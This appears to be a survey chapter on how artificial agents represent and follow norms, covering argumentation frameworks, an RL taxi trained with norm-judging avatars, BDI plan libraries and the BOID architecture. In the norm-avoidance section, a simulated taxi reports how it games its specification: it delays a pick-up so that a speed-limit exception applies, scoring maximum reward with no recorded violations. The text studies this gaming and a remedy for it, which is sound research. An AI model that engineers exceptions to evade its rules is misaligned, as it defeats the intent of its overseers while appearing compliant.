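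1. It checks whether the attacks between the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter.
2. It combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments.
3. It applies rules of its own about which stakeholder has priority in this context.

Combining norms can produce an exception that no single stakeholder's norms imply. Suppose a railway's norms excuse passengers when the machines are out of order, and a passenger association's norms count a machine that refuses cash as out of order. Together, the two sets of norms excuse a passenger who has only cash.

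Stakeholders have to foresee the sensitive situations when they write their norms, and two recommendations may still be equally justified. Liao and colleagues accept such ties because other methods of reaching agreement also produce them, and because argumentation makes explanations easy. The program can justify a recommendation by showing the argument behind it and the arguments that defeated its attackers.

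### Pinocchio as a learning agent

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, uses a modified Jiminy to train a reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns which actions bring more reward. The original Jiminy suits it poorly because Jiminy approves actions in advance, so it cannot learn from their consequences, and has to do its heavy computation while the agent is running.

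Alcaraz's design, π-NoCCHIO, judges the result of each action instead. During training it repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program translates the new situation into facts, such as "on the road".
2. The avatars turn these facts into arguments for and against applying each norm.
3. For each norm, a "judge" merges the arguments into one graph and computes an extension, preferably the grounded one.
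4. If the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on a city street where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar supplies an exception for taxis, which attacks the norm. The law enforcement avatar supplies the argument that parking is available nearby, which attacks the exception. This reinstates the norm, and the judge returns −1.

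If a norm and another argument attack each other, a ranking of the avatars can remove one of the two attacks. If the ranking also fails to resolve the conflict, the judge treats the norm as not in force. This default favours the agent, though a more cautious designer could have chosen the opposite.

The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the most rewarding of these. In an illustration from the thesis, a taxi wants to pick up a customer near a car park, and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

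| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. Alcaraz keeps the estimates separate because a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty if they were combined into a single score.

After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private, and reconnect them if investigators need to examine an accident. Without the avatars, the taxi, like the keep-right robots, follows norms without representing them.

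Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned a reward of 77, compared with a maximum of 79 without violations. It lost the two points because it could not tell exactly when morning ended, which was when an argument about taxis that are not in service stopped applying. In another version, a simulated human operator sometimes cancelled the exception to the speed limit, and the taxi learned to slow down when this happened. A variant of the agent that tolerated one violation took a short cut across the pavement for a higher reward.

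Computing the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average on a laptop, so graph size should not be an obstacle. Writing such a graph by hand would take far longer, and most users of a machine lack both the time and the training.

### Extracting the arguments from past decisions

Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA builds the graphs from records of past decisions. Each record lists the facts of a situation and whether somebody took a certain action. Every possible fact, such as "machines = broken", can become an argument, and a target argument stands for the action. The search starts from the target alone and adds one attack at a time. It ranks graphs first by how many of the recorded decisions they predict, then by how few attacks they contain. To predict a new decision, the program keeps only the arguments whose facts hold and checks whether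 the target is in the grounded extension.

ARIA averaged 91.5 per cent accuracy on six public data sets, against about 89.5 per cent for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Its whole lead comes from one data set on heart disease, where it scored 79.3 per cent against 57.8. On the other five, the support vector machine averaged about two percentage points better. ARIA therefore loses little accuracy while producing a graph that people can inspect.

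These data sets cover medical diagnoses, votes in Congress, types of wine and the like, so we can learn little about norms from them. A more relevant set contains 200 choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare. ARIA's graph reached 98.4 per cent on this set. In one case, its justification for sparing two people over five was that the two were crossing legally, the five were crossing illegally, and the number of children in each group was equal.

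Even a perfectly accurate graph may not show people's reasons for acting. If a station's ticket machines tend to fail in wet weather, ARIA might learn that rain is an exception to the ticket norm, when people are travelling without tickets because the machines are broken. ARIA also has to be given the norm, since it looks only for exceptions. Alcaraz leaves the discovery of norms to other methods.

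### Norm avoidance

Suppose a passenger jams the ticket machine so that she can travel free. Argument *C* is now true, so *B* is defeated and *A* is accepted. The result is the same as if the machine had broken by itself, because the graph doesn't record how a fact became true. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance: an agent brings about an exception to a norm and then uses that exception to avoid violating it. People did this during the Covid lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

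The simulated taxi found the trick without being prompted. In one version of the grid, waiting before the pick-up was not penalised, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, which suspended the speed limit. The taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger and then drove fast. It earned the maximum reward of 140.5 with no violations, so a designer who looked only at the scores would have thought it behaved perfectly.

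Alcaraz's definition depends on who caused the exception. An agent is responsible for it if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. Using an exception is legitimate if outside events created it and no fully compliant route to the goal exists. It is also legitimate if the agent created the exception while pursuing another goal by permitted means, and could not have reached that goal otherwise. (Read literally, the formal definition requires both conditions at once, but the test cases treat either as enough.)

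To discourage avoidance, Alcaraz gives the agent further estimates, including one of how often it will fail to comply with a norm that it has suspended through its own actions. The agent minimises violations first, then this kind of failure, and only later considers reward. He tested three versions on six small hand-built problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it gains by lingering at a stop to collect more passengers. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, while the three versions did so in four, five and six.

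The version that solved all six problems also needs the designer to mark which situations count as reaching a goal. Alcaraz wrote both the definition and the problems, and he allows that readers may disagree about one of the problems. In it, a household uses less than its share of a common energy pool to help its neighbours, which happens to entitle it to buy cheap energy from the national grid. He counts the purchase as legitimate, but others might not, because the household profits from its own generosity and the agent's estimates contain nothing about its motives. Every action in the six problems has a certain outcome, so the results do not show how well the remedy would work in a less predictable setting.

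### What argumentation adds to defeasible logic

A defeasible logic gives the same answers in the ticket example if a stronger rule lifts the obligation when the machines are broken. This agreement is to be expected, since Dung showed in 1995 that several existing logics of default reasoning are special cases of his frameworks. Argumentation needs priorities as much as defeasible logic does, as the marijuana example shows.

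Priorities in a defeasible logic can make it hard to tell a lapsed norm from a violated one. Alcaraz's judge distinguishes them because it reports a violation only when the program still accepts the norm and the facts contradict it.

Argumentation is most useful when the norms come from several parties. A designer can add or remove an avatar without rewriting the others, and does not need to merge all the norms into one consistent rule book first. The graph also shows whose argument defeated whose, which helps a family understand why its house called the police. These benefits are smaller for a railway that writes all its own ticket rules, and a simple defeasible logic may suit it better because it is faster.

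## The belief–desire–intention agent and the norms built into it

A deontic logic or an argumentation framework can be used to derive that a passenger ought to buy a ticket, but it does not make her buy one. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, observes that deontic logic covers only a small part of practical reasoning, which also includes planning, choosing between actions, committing to them and carrying them out. The BDI agent is designed for these other tasks. In its classic form it has no component for norms, so a designer who wants the agent to travel with a ticket has to build this into its goals, its plans or the way it chooses between them.

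### Why an agent needs intentions

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are more than a mixture of beliefs and desires. Someone who intends to do something is committed to it, and this commitment shapes her later reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlined an artificial agent based on this idea.

They started from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and make its conclusions useless. An agent can save time by settling some matters in advance. For example, once a woman has planned to attend a meeting, she only needs to work out how to get there. She can ignore any option that would make her miss it, and she can make other plans on the assumption that she will attend.

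Such plans have to be fairly stable, because an agent that keeps reconsidering them saves no time. They can also be partial. Someone may decide to buy a book without yet deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use.

In the outline, a "compatibility filter" rejects options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, so the agent spends no time weighing them. Spending all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan merely to buy it. A "filter override" lists conditions under which the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway. If the override is too sensitive, the agent constantly reconsiders its plans, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses emergencies.

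### From a logic of intention to a program

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) expresses Bratman's theory in a modal logic with three operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND. Each possible world is a tree whose branches are the choices still open to the agent. An agent intends *p* if *p* is true in every world that fits its intentions, and BEL and GOAL work the same way. Desires may conflict, but goals are desires the agent has chosen to pursue, so they must be consistent and the agent must believe it can achieve them. The logic also allows an agent to intend an action without intending the side effects it expects. For example, a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts can intend the filling without intending the pain.

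In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff gave both desires and intentions the axioms K and D, together with the rule that an agent desires and intends every logical truth. Standard deontic logic uses the same axioms and rule for obligation, so intention has some of the same oddities. For example, in this logic a passenger who intends to buy a ticket also intends to buy or forge one. The BDI logic has no operator for obligation, so it can express that a passenger believes she has a ticket, wants one or intends to get one, but not that she ought to have one.

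Rao and Georgeff simplified their agents so that the agents did not have to run this logic. The proofs that an ideal version would need are not computable, and a theorem prover could take a "potentially unbounded" time to reach a decision. In the simpler design, beliefs are a list of plain facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if … then", and intentions are stacks of plans that the agent has started. The logic was still useful for checking a design before it ran.

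Their main application was OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for tasks such as putting the aircraft in order, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once.

In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language for BDI agents, and many later BDI systems follow its pattern. According to Adam and Gaudou, in *BDI agents in social simulations*, all implementations have a plan library, a collection of ready-made plans. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, explain that agents use such plans because working out a sequence of actions from scratch is often too slow for an agent that has to act in close to real time.

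### One reasoning cycle

A plan in AgentSpeak(L) has a triggering event, a context that must hold before the agent may choose the plan, and a body that lists what to do. A small library for a commuter could look like this:

| Plan | Triggering event | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride | new goal: be in the city | has a ticket | board the train |
| Buy and ride | new goal: be in the city | has no ticket; ticket machine works | get a ticket, then board the train |
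| Cycle | new goal: be in the city | weather is dry | cycle to the city |
| Use the machine | new goal: get a ticket | has enough money | select a ticket, then pay |

Suppose the agent has no ticket, the machine works and the weather is dry. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, takes an event from a queue. Here the agent has just acquired the goal of being in the city.
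2. It collects the relevant plans, whose triggering event matches. These are the first three.
3. It keeps the applicable plans, whose context holds according to the agent's beliefs. These are "buy and ride" and "cycle".
4. A selection function, which the designer can write, picks one of them, say "buy and ride". This plan becomes an intention.
5. The interpreter picks one of the agent's current intentions and carries out its next step.

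Here the next step, getting a ticket, is a goal, so it produces a new event. In the following cycle only "use the machine" is relevant, and the interpreter places it on top of "buy and ride". The agent selects a ticket and pays, which completes the upper plan, then returns to "buy and ride" and boards. Like the woman with her credit cards, it did not decide how to get a ticket until it needed one.

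This agent always has a ticket when it takes the train, but its plan library contains no norm. The library lists "has a ticket" in the same column as dry weather.

### Where a designer can put the norm

One option is to make the norm a desire by giving the agent the goal of having a ticket whenever it enters a station. The agent can then use any plan that achieves this, such as fetching its season ticket from home. However, the program stores "have a ticket" in the same form as "be in the city", so the agent cannot distinguish the railway's requirement from its own desires. If every plan for getting a ticket fails, the agent may drop the goal and board anyway. The program then doesn't mark the journey as a violation, and the agent has no reason to expect a fine.

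The table above puts the norm in a context condition instead, so the agent never boards without a ticket. The designer can add exceptions, such as "has a ticket, or all the machines are broken", but has to think of them beforehand. The agent also cannot distinguish a forbidden action from an impossible one, because "has a ticket" and "the train is at the platform" are conditions of the same kind.

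A designer can also leave plans out. An aircraft in OASIS could have met its arrival time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but its plan library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Saving fuel was the designers' preference rather than a norm, but a designer could enforce a prohibition in the same way, by omitting every plan in which the agent boards without a ticket. Omitting plans could not enforce an obligation, because the agent needs a plan to fulfil it.

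A programmer can at least read and change a context condition. When a prohibition consists of leaving out a plan, nobody inspecting the library can tell whether its designer ruled the action out or never thought of it. Rao and Georgeff counted it as an advantage that users can add plans without changing the existing ones, but this also means a later programmer may add a plan for the forbidden action without realising it was forbidden.

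The last place to put norms is the filter on options. Bratman and colleagues' filter compares options with the agent's own plans, but a designer could extend it to check them against a list of prohibitions too. The single prohibition "do not board without a ticket" would then apply to every plan in the library, including any added later. With an override for medical emergencies, the agent could at least consider boarding to help. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a similar filter outside the agent. A supervising program translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible logic, then removes non-compliant actions from a learning agent's options.

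This kind of filter already contains an explicit norm, but the agent may use the norm only for a yes-or-no test, and a filter cannot make the agent buy a ticket.

### Built-in and explicit norms compared

The two kinds of design handle the railway's conflicting rules about phones differently. When an inspector asks a BDI agent in the quiet coach for its ticket, one plan might be to take the phone out and another to apologise and leave it in the bag. Both plans are applicable, so the selection function picks one, perhaps the first in the plan library. This avoids a contradiction but leaves the agent with no record that it broke a rule.

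Standard deontic logic runs into a contradiction here. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, avoid it by restricting the logic. Obligations and prohibitions apply to simple statements such as "the phone is out", or to other norms, but never to combinations with "and" or "or". An action can then be both obligatory and forbidden without anything else following. The designer gives each norm a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. If the duty to show a ticket has weight 5 and the ban on phones has weight 1, the agent takes out its phone and accepts a violation of weight 1.

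Under the restriction, "buy or forge a ticket" can also no longer be an obligation, so the forger cannot use it as an excuse. Because the logic has an operator for belief, it can express that the inspector believes passengers ought to have a ticket, which the pairs of input/output logic cannot express.

Deliberate violation is harder for both kinds of design. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes normative multi-agent systems as systems whose agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms. A BDI agent cannot make this decision if its norm is a context condition or a missing plan. If the norm is a desire, the agent can act against it, but only in the way it might give up any other desire.

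A deontic logic can represent violations, but by itself it does not determine which violation an agent should choose. Engesser and Ciabattoni add a method for choosing, but it counts only norm violations, so the price of a ticket affects the choice only if the designer adds thrift as another norm. An agent that weighs the price against a duty needs both explicit norms and its own goals. The BOID architecture was an early attempt to provide both.

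BDI agents are good at explaining what they do. Adam and Gaudou argue that people normally explain behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, so users without training in computer science can follow such an agent's reasoning. If somebody asks why the commuter agent went to the machine, the program can cite the goal of being in the city and the belief that the machine worked. It cannot cite the ticket norm, because the program contains no statement of it. A logic-based agent can name the norm and the fact that triggered it, but its norms do not explain why it was travelling.

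### Are deontic logics too slow?

BDI agents are generally considered fast and deontic logics slow. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, call traditional logics such as deontic logic "generally computationally intractable for real-time applications", including conversations between people and robots. Their robot combines a BDI agent with fuzzy rules, whose conditions, such as "the person is close", can be partly true.

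They cite three works in support: Saul Kripke's classic paper on the meaning of modal logic, a paper on a logic of knowledge and probability, and a three-page workshop paper on norms and robots. This is a weak basis for a claim about deontic logics in general.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) provides better but mixed evidence. It concludes that modal logics generally make moral reasoning intractable, and that adding time, knowledge and several agents makes it more complex still. But it also reports that Governatori and colleagues have built a tractable defeasible deontic logic that handles obligations and two kinds of permission. In exchange, its rules can contain only simple statements, their negations, and obligations or permissions concerning these. This is enough to express the ticket norm and its fine.

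Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic lies in between. Without the belief operator, checking whether a set of its sentences is consistent is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. Reasoning about the beliefs of several agents is generally harder. Under certain conditions, such as the agent's relevant beliefs being true, a program can translate the search for the best decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem that existing solvers can handle. The solver must satisfy some constraints and maximise the total weight of the others it satisfies. A fast answer isn't guaranteed. This matters more for a robot such as SONAR, which collects new sensor data every 0.2 seconds to keep up with a conversation, than for an agent with several minutes to buy a ticket and only a few dozen norms to consider.

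Speed comparisons are also often unfair, because they set a full deontic logic against a simplified BDI system. Rao and Georgeff's agents were fast because they did not use the BDI logic at run time. Simplifying deontic logic as well makes the gap much smaller. The claim is plausible for rich modal logics but false for restricted ones.

Alcaraz notes that methods based on deontic logic often work poorly in large, continuous environments where it is unclear what an action will lead to. This seems a more serious problem for explicit norms than slow theorem proving, because a faster prover would not solve it.

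### The argument against supplied norms

All the designs described so far depend on somebody to supply the norms. The case against this has three steps:

1. An open system contains norms that the agent's designer did not foresee.
2. The agent's norms change only when someone changes them.
3. The agent will therefore violate some norms without knowing it.

Oren and Meneguzzi list four assumptions that designers of normative systems often make, in various combinations:

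- The set of norms is fixed when the system is designed.
- Agents that join are immediately told all the norms.
- The set of agents does not change.
- All agents know the existing norms.

They argue that if any one of these assumptions fails, agents must be able to identify norms or risk "unwittingly violating" them. This is a little too strong. If new agents keep arriving but each receives the full list of norms on arrival, they all know the norms. Norms can also change safely if the system announces every change. The risk arises when nobody tells the agents about the norms, so the second and fourth assumptions matter most.

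The third step of the argument also depends on the agent's behaviour conflicting with the unforeseen norm. An agent may instead comply by luck, for example by standing on the right of an escalator where that is the local custom.

A classic BDI agent is poorly equipped to notice a conflict. Suppose the railway begins to require passengers to stamp their tickets before boarding. The agent boards with an unstamped ticket, and an inspector fines it. The fine reaches the agent as an event, but if that event triggers no plan in its library, the agent does nothing and boards with an unstamped ticket again the next day. A logic-based agent has the same problem, because it cannot derive a norm about stamping from its norms about buying tickets and paying fines.

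Someone could tell the agent about the new rule. The railway will have published it, and Oren and Meneguzzi accept that written norms can be easy to obtain. Telling the agent would work for much of the law, since legislators publish laws so that people can obey them. Changing the agent's plans can also be quick. When Rao and Georgeff's colleagues replaced Fortran rules with plans in an air combat simulator, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

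However, Oren and Meneguzzi mention several obstacles. The connection may be too slow to send all the norms, or the agent and the system may lack a shared vocabulary. For example, an agent that records only whether it has a ticket cannot interpret the term "stamped".

Telling a BDI agent about a norm is also not enough to make the agent follow it. A logic-based agent with the right vocabulary can add the norm to its other formulas and immediately draw conclusions from it. A BDI agent can store the belief that passengers must stamp their tickets, but this belief has no effect until somebody rewrites the "buy and ride" plan to refer to it.

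An agent may also learn of a norm too late for it to change what the agent does. Rao and Georgeff describe a "single-minded" agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or can no longer succeed. In OASIS, the agent that sequenced the landings likewise kept to its chosen order even if the wind changed, as long as the next aircraft could still arrive on time. A single-minded commuter that learns of the stamping rule on its way to the platform will still board, because the rule does not make boarding impossible.

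Other norms are not written down. Few railways publish a rule that passengers should let others off before they board, or say how loudly one may talk in the evening, so a newcomer has to learn these norms from what other passengers do and say. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote their robot's social norms by hand. The robot completed about 80 per cent of its tasks in conversations with people, but some of the norms turned out to be too simple, and they concluded that writing rules by hand for every situation is not generally feasible.

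## BOID, which gives obligations a component of their own

An agent that weighs its own wishes against a duty has to store both and keep them distinct. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed an agent with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, hence the name. They had in mind an agent that receives more demands than it can meet. Its main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow, and finding a way to fulfil them is secondary.

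BOID produces the agent's goals before the BDI cycle begins. That cycle starts when the agent acquires a goal, such as being in the city. The agent then looks for a plan to achieve it. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) list producing goals as one difference between BOID and an older BDI system, the Procedural Reasoning System, which selects from goals it already has. In BOID, a separate planning component then looks for actions that achieve the chosen goals.

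### How the program builds an extension

Each component contains conditional rules of the form *a* ⇒ *w*, "if *a*, then *w*". In the belief component, a rule means that the agent believes *w* when *a* holds. In the obligation component, it means that the agent ought to bring about *w*, and so on. The intention component holds "prior" intentions, which the agent committed to in earlier decisions. The agent also has a set of observations, which no rule can override.

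A priority function, written *ρ*, gives every rule a whole number, and rules with lower numbers go first. The program starts with the observations and repeats these steps:

1. Find the applicable rules. A rule *a* ⇒ *w* is applicable if the set already contains *a* and contains neither *w* nor ¬*w*.
2. Choose the applicable rule with the lowest number.
3. Add its conclusion to the set, with everything that follows logically.
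4. Stop when no rule is applicable.

The finished set is called an extension. (The condition that *w* must be new comes from Dastani and van der Torre. Without it, as in the 2001 definition, the rule with the lowest number would remain applicable after its first use and block all the others.)

### Smoking after dinner

Suppose a diner has finished her meal in a bistro. She would like a cigarette, but people ought not to smoke in restaurants. The observations are "bistro" and "dinner over", and the agent has four rules:

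| Component | Rule | Number in a social agent | Number in a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | bistro ⇒ restaurant | 1 | 1 |
| Belief | smoke ⇒ waiter complains | 2 | 2 |
| Obligation | restaurant ⇒ ¬smoke | 3 | 4 |
| Desire | dinner over ⇒ smoke | 4 | 3 |

The social agent proceeds as follows:

1. The first belief rule and the desire rule are applicable. The belief rule has the lower number, so the program adds "restaurant".
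2. The obligation rule is now applicable too. It goes before the desire rule, so the program adds "¬smoke".
3. The desire rule would contradict "¬smoke", so it is no longer applicable, and the program stops.

The extension is {bistro, dinner over, restaurant, ¬smoke}, and the diner leaves her cigarettes in her bag. The selfish agent takes the same first step and then diverges:

1. The program adds "restaurant".
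2. The desire rule goes before the obligation rule, so the program adds "smoke".
3. The second belief rule is now applicable, and the program adds "waiter complains".
4. The obligation rule would contradict "smoke", so the program stops.

This extension is {bistro, dinner over, restaurant, smoke, waiter complains}. The agent predicts the complaint only after it has decided to smoke, and this version of the program cannot reverse that decision. The extension also does not record that the agent has broken a rule. Another program would have to find the violation by comparing the extension with the stored obligations, much as in input/output logic.

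Broersen and colleagues call the return to the belief rules in step 3 a feedback loop. It matters most when an obligation and a desire conflict only indirectly. In an example from Dastani and van der Torre, an agent intends to go to a conference in Washington. It ought to take a cheap room, wants to stay near the conference site, and believes that no room near the site is cheap. A social agent accepts the cheap room first, and the belief rules then add that the room is not near the site, which blocks the desire. If the program had collected all the obligations and desires before applying the belief rules, it would have accepted a cheap room near the site, even though the agent believes there is none.

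The numbers only rank the rules and cannot express how much is at stake, so the selfish diner smokes whether the fine is 5 euros or 500. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing the components further, so that an agent can rank some obligations above some desires and others below them. This helps with a desire that is always weak or an obligation that is always serious, but the designer still has to fix the order in advance.

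### Agent types as orderings

The four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders in which beliefs come first, and call agents that use them realistic. An agent that applies its desires before its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. For example, it may want a long holiday and believe it cannot get time off work, yet end up with an extension that contains both the holiday and the lack of time off.

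The letters of each name below give the order in which the components apply:

| Order | Obligations against desires | Place of prior intentions |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social | before both |
| BIDO | selfish | before both |
| BOID | social | between them |
| BDIO | selfish | between them |
| BODI | social | after both |
| BDOI | selfish | after both |

Agents of the first two types are called "stable" or "simple-minded" because they stick to what they have already decided. BODI and BDOI agents are "open-minded". An agent is "super-social" if obligations come directly after beliefs, and "super-selfish" if desires do.

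Even a social agent may therefore smoke in a restaurant. Suppose the diner intended that morning to have a cigarette with a friend after the meal. A BIOD agent applies this intention before the obligation not to smoke, so it smokes, whereas a BOID agent does not. Broersen and colleagues accept the BIOD result because, as Bratman argued, intentions are supposed to make behaviour stable. In their own example, a man intends to go to the cinema and then finds that he ought to visit his mother. He goes to the cinema unless something makes him reconsider.

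A designer can also leave part of the order open by giving several rules the same number. The program then tries each of them and may produce more than one extension. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that intends to smoke but also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas, and believes it is in one. If the two intentions have equal priority, the agent smokes in one extension and refrains in the other. If the more specific intention has priority, the program produces only the second extension.

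Complete extensions allow an agent to consider the consequences of an action before committing to it. Broersen and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Dignum and others. Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, but cannot do both. If he does not intend to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but if Al says nothing, people may come to regard him as unreliable. An agent that compares only the two promises will overlook this risk.

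In the fuller version of BOID, an extra component therefore ranks the finished extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner finds no feasible plan, it gets the next best. The ranking is the weak point of the design. Broersen and colleagues list several methods, such as choosing at random or choosing the extension that satisfies the most desires, but they say that all have drawbacks and leave the question for later research. So the design lets Al see the bad consequences of his silence but doesn't determine how much they should count.

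### Why obligations are separate from desires

Broersen and colleagues call obligations the most controversial of the four components. A designer could store "do not smoke in restaurants" as another desire, and the priority numbers would still settle its conflict with the wish to smoke. A separate component for obligations is therefore not necessary to avoid contradictions.

One reason to give obligations their own component is that they come from outside the agent, while desires come from inside. An agent needs both to take account of other people's claims and still be able to refuse them. Broersen and colleagues also argue that autonomous agents need explicit norms because such agents can violate a norm, and must be able to drop one when two conflict. This answers a common view among programmers that a program needs no explicit norms because it already does what it should.

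The separation also allows a designer to turn a selfish agent into a social one by changing the order of two components, without going through its rules one by one. Dastani and van der Torre think this is useful when nobody can specify in advance what the agent should do in each situation.

Separate components can also reason in different ways. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes each component using its own selection of rules from input/output logic. A belief component can sensibly repeat its input as output, since an agent should believe what it observes. A desire component should not repeat its input, because the dental patient would then also want the pain.

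Other BDI-like designs have also added obligations. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) compares BOID with a normative version of the KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) agent. The ordinary KGP agent already drops an intention when a change in its surroundings makes the action impossible, so it can handle some of BOID's conflicts without a new component. The normative version adds obligations, which the ordinary agent lacks.

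### Three rankings instead of one order

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg divide an agent's motives more finely in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*. They reserve the word "norm" for the stable standards of a group, which they describe as the desires of the society. For them, an obligation binds one agent to another and usually results from something the first agent did, such as placing an order. The agent turns its desires, obligations and norms into a consistent set of goals before forming intentions.

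The logic extends dyadic deontic logic by using more than one ranking of worlds. For norms, the ranking depends on a world's benefit to society. For obligations, it depends on the punishment for a violation. For desires, a world ranks higher if it satisfies more of them. The notation for an obligation includes the agent that has it, the agent it is directed to, and the society that enforces it. Obligations from one source must be consistent, but those from different sources may conflict, as a promise to Bill may conflict with a promise to Chris.

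The three rankings can each favour a different action. In the main example, a software agent searching for a book for its user commits to buying three copies through a run of bad timing. The user needs only one and can spend at most 50 dollars.

| Seller | Price | Cost of not paying | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | a $10 cancellation fee | obligations |
| eBay | $35 | damage to the agent's public reputation | norms |
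| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | some inconvenience | desires |

The norms favour eBay because they give public commitments priority over private ones. The user's desire is simply to pay as little as possible.

Dignum and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, no general method for merging such rankings can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that no single ranking may always decide the result. Designers often drop this condition, which results in fixed orders like those in BOID. A "dutiful" agent puts obligations above norms and norms above desires, a "social" agent lets norms prevail, and a "hedonistic" agent lets desires prevail.

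A designer could instead convert all three rankings into scores on a common scale. A large benefit could then outweigh a minor violation, which is impossible in BOID. However, Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would be the same in every situation, even though ten dollars matters less to someone with a higher income.

They propose a simple rule for choosing between two options: take the one favoured by at least two of the three sources. They argue that when an obligation and a desire both go against a norm, the agent chose to take on the obligation and so apparently regards it as more important than the norm. This seems too generous, because a diner who wants to smoke could promise to join a friend for a cigarette, and the promise and the desire would together override the norm against smoking. An agent could escape almost any norm this way if it found someone to accept the promise.

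The rule does not help with the book, since each source supports a different seller. Negotiation and luck remove the conflict instead. Amazon waives its fee, and the agent can cancel its eBay bid because the seller misdescribed the goods. The agent then buys from El Cheapo without having to rank its motives.

### Where BOID gives odd answers

Almost twenty years after the first paper, one of BOID's designers reviewed it in a talk. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, described the method as "greedy", because it always applies the best applicable rule without looking ahead. He illustrated the risk with an agent of type BIOD that has these rules:

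- Intention: go to the party.
- Desire: if you go to the party, drive.
- Intention: if you drive, do not drink.
- Obligation: if you go to the party, drink with your friends.

The agent first accepts going to the party. The intention not to drink does not apply yet, because the agent has not decided to drive. The obligation comes next, so the agent decides to drink, and then the desire makes it decide to drive. The intention not to drink now applies, but it conflicts with the earlier decision to drink, so the program ignores it and the agent will drink and drive.

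The agent fails to infer from "if you drive, do not drink" that it should not drive if it drinks. Broersen leaves open whether this is an error, but few people would want such an agent to drive. Adding the second rule as an intention would solve the problem, because the program would apply it before the desire to drive. But designers would then have to remember to write many of their rules in both directions.

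Chisholm's puzzle also causes trouble in some versions. Broersen writes the fourth sentence as an intention not to help the neighbours. If intentions and obligations have equal priority, BOID produces two extensions, of which he accepts only one. If intentions have higher priority, BOID gives the correct answer.

The passenger who has already boarded without a ticket is an easier case, because the missing ticket is an observation. The rule "buy a ticket" contradicts this observation and does not apply, but the rule "if you have no ticket, pay the fine" does. A social agent therefore pays the fine. A selfish agent that wants to keep its money refuses, and BOID can represent this refusal, which the deontic logics could not derive from norms alone.

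Broersen traces several of the difficulties to what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas desires, obligations and intentions are about making the world match them. A BOID extension contains both kinds without distinguishing them. The selfish diner's extension, for example, includes "smoke", a goal, and "waiter complains", a prediction, so a planner using only the extension has no basis for excluding the complaint from its goals.

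BOID can also draw predictions from a desire before the agent has decided to act on it. Suppose someone would like to visit the dentist to see the dentist's new Tesla. She believes that visits to the dentist hurt, so BOID adds the pain to the extension. Broersen considers this wrong because she has not decided to go. He also asks why the planner comes last, since the agent may spend effort resolving conflicts about things it cannot bring about.

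### BOID* and reasoning back from a purpose

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) revised the architecture into BOID*, which separates the two directions of reasoning. Ordinary rules still lead from facts to actions. Obligations and desires now use abductive rules of the form "in order to achieve *a*, do *b*", which work backwards from a result to what would bring it about.

Suppose an agent is on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, when it sees a child drowning. In the original BOID, the agent has two obligation rules, "if you have promised, go to the meeting" and "if a child is drowning, help". The designer gives the second a higher priority, so the agent helps, but the program contains no reason for the priority.

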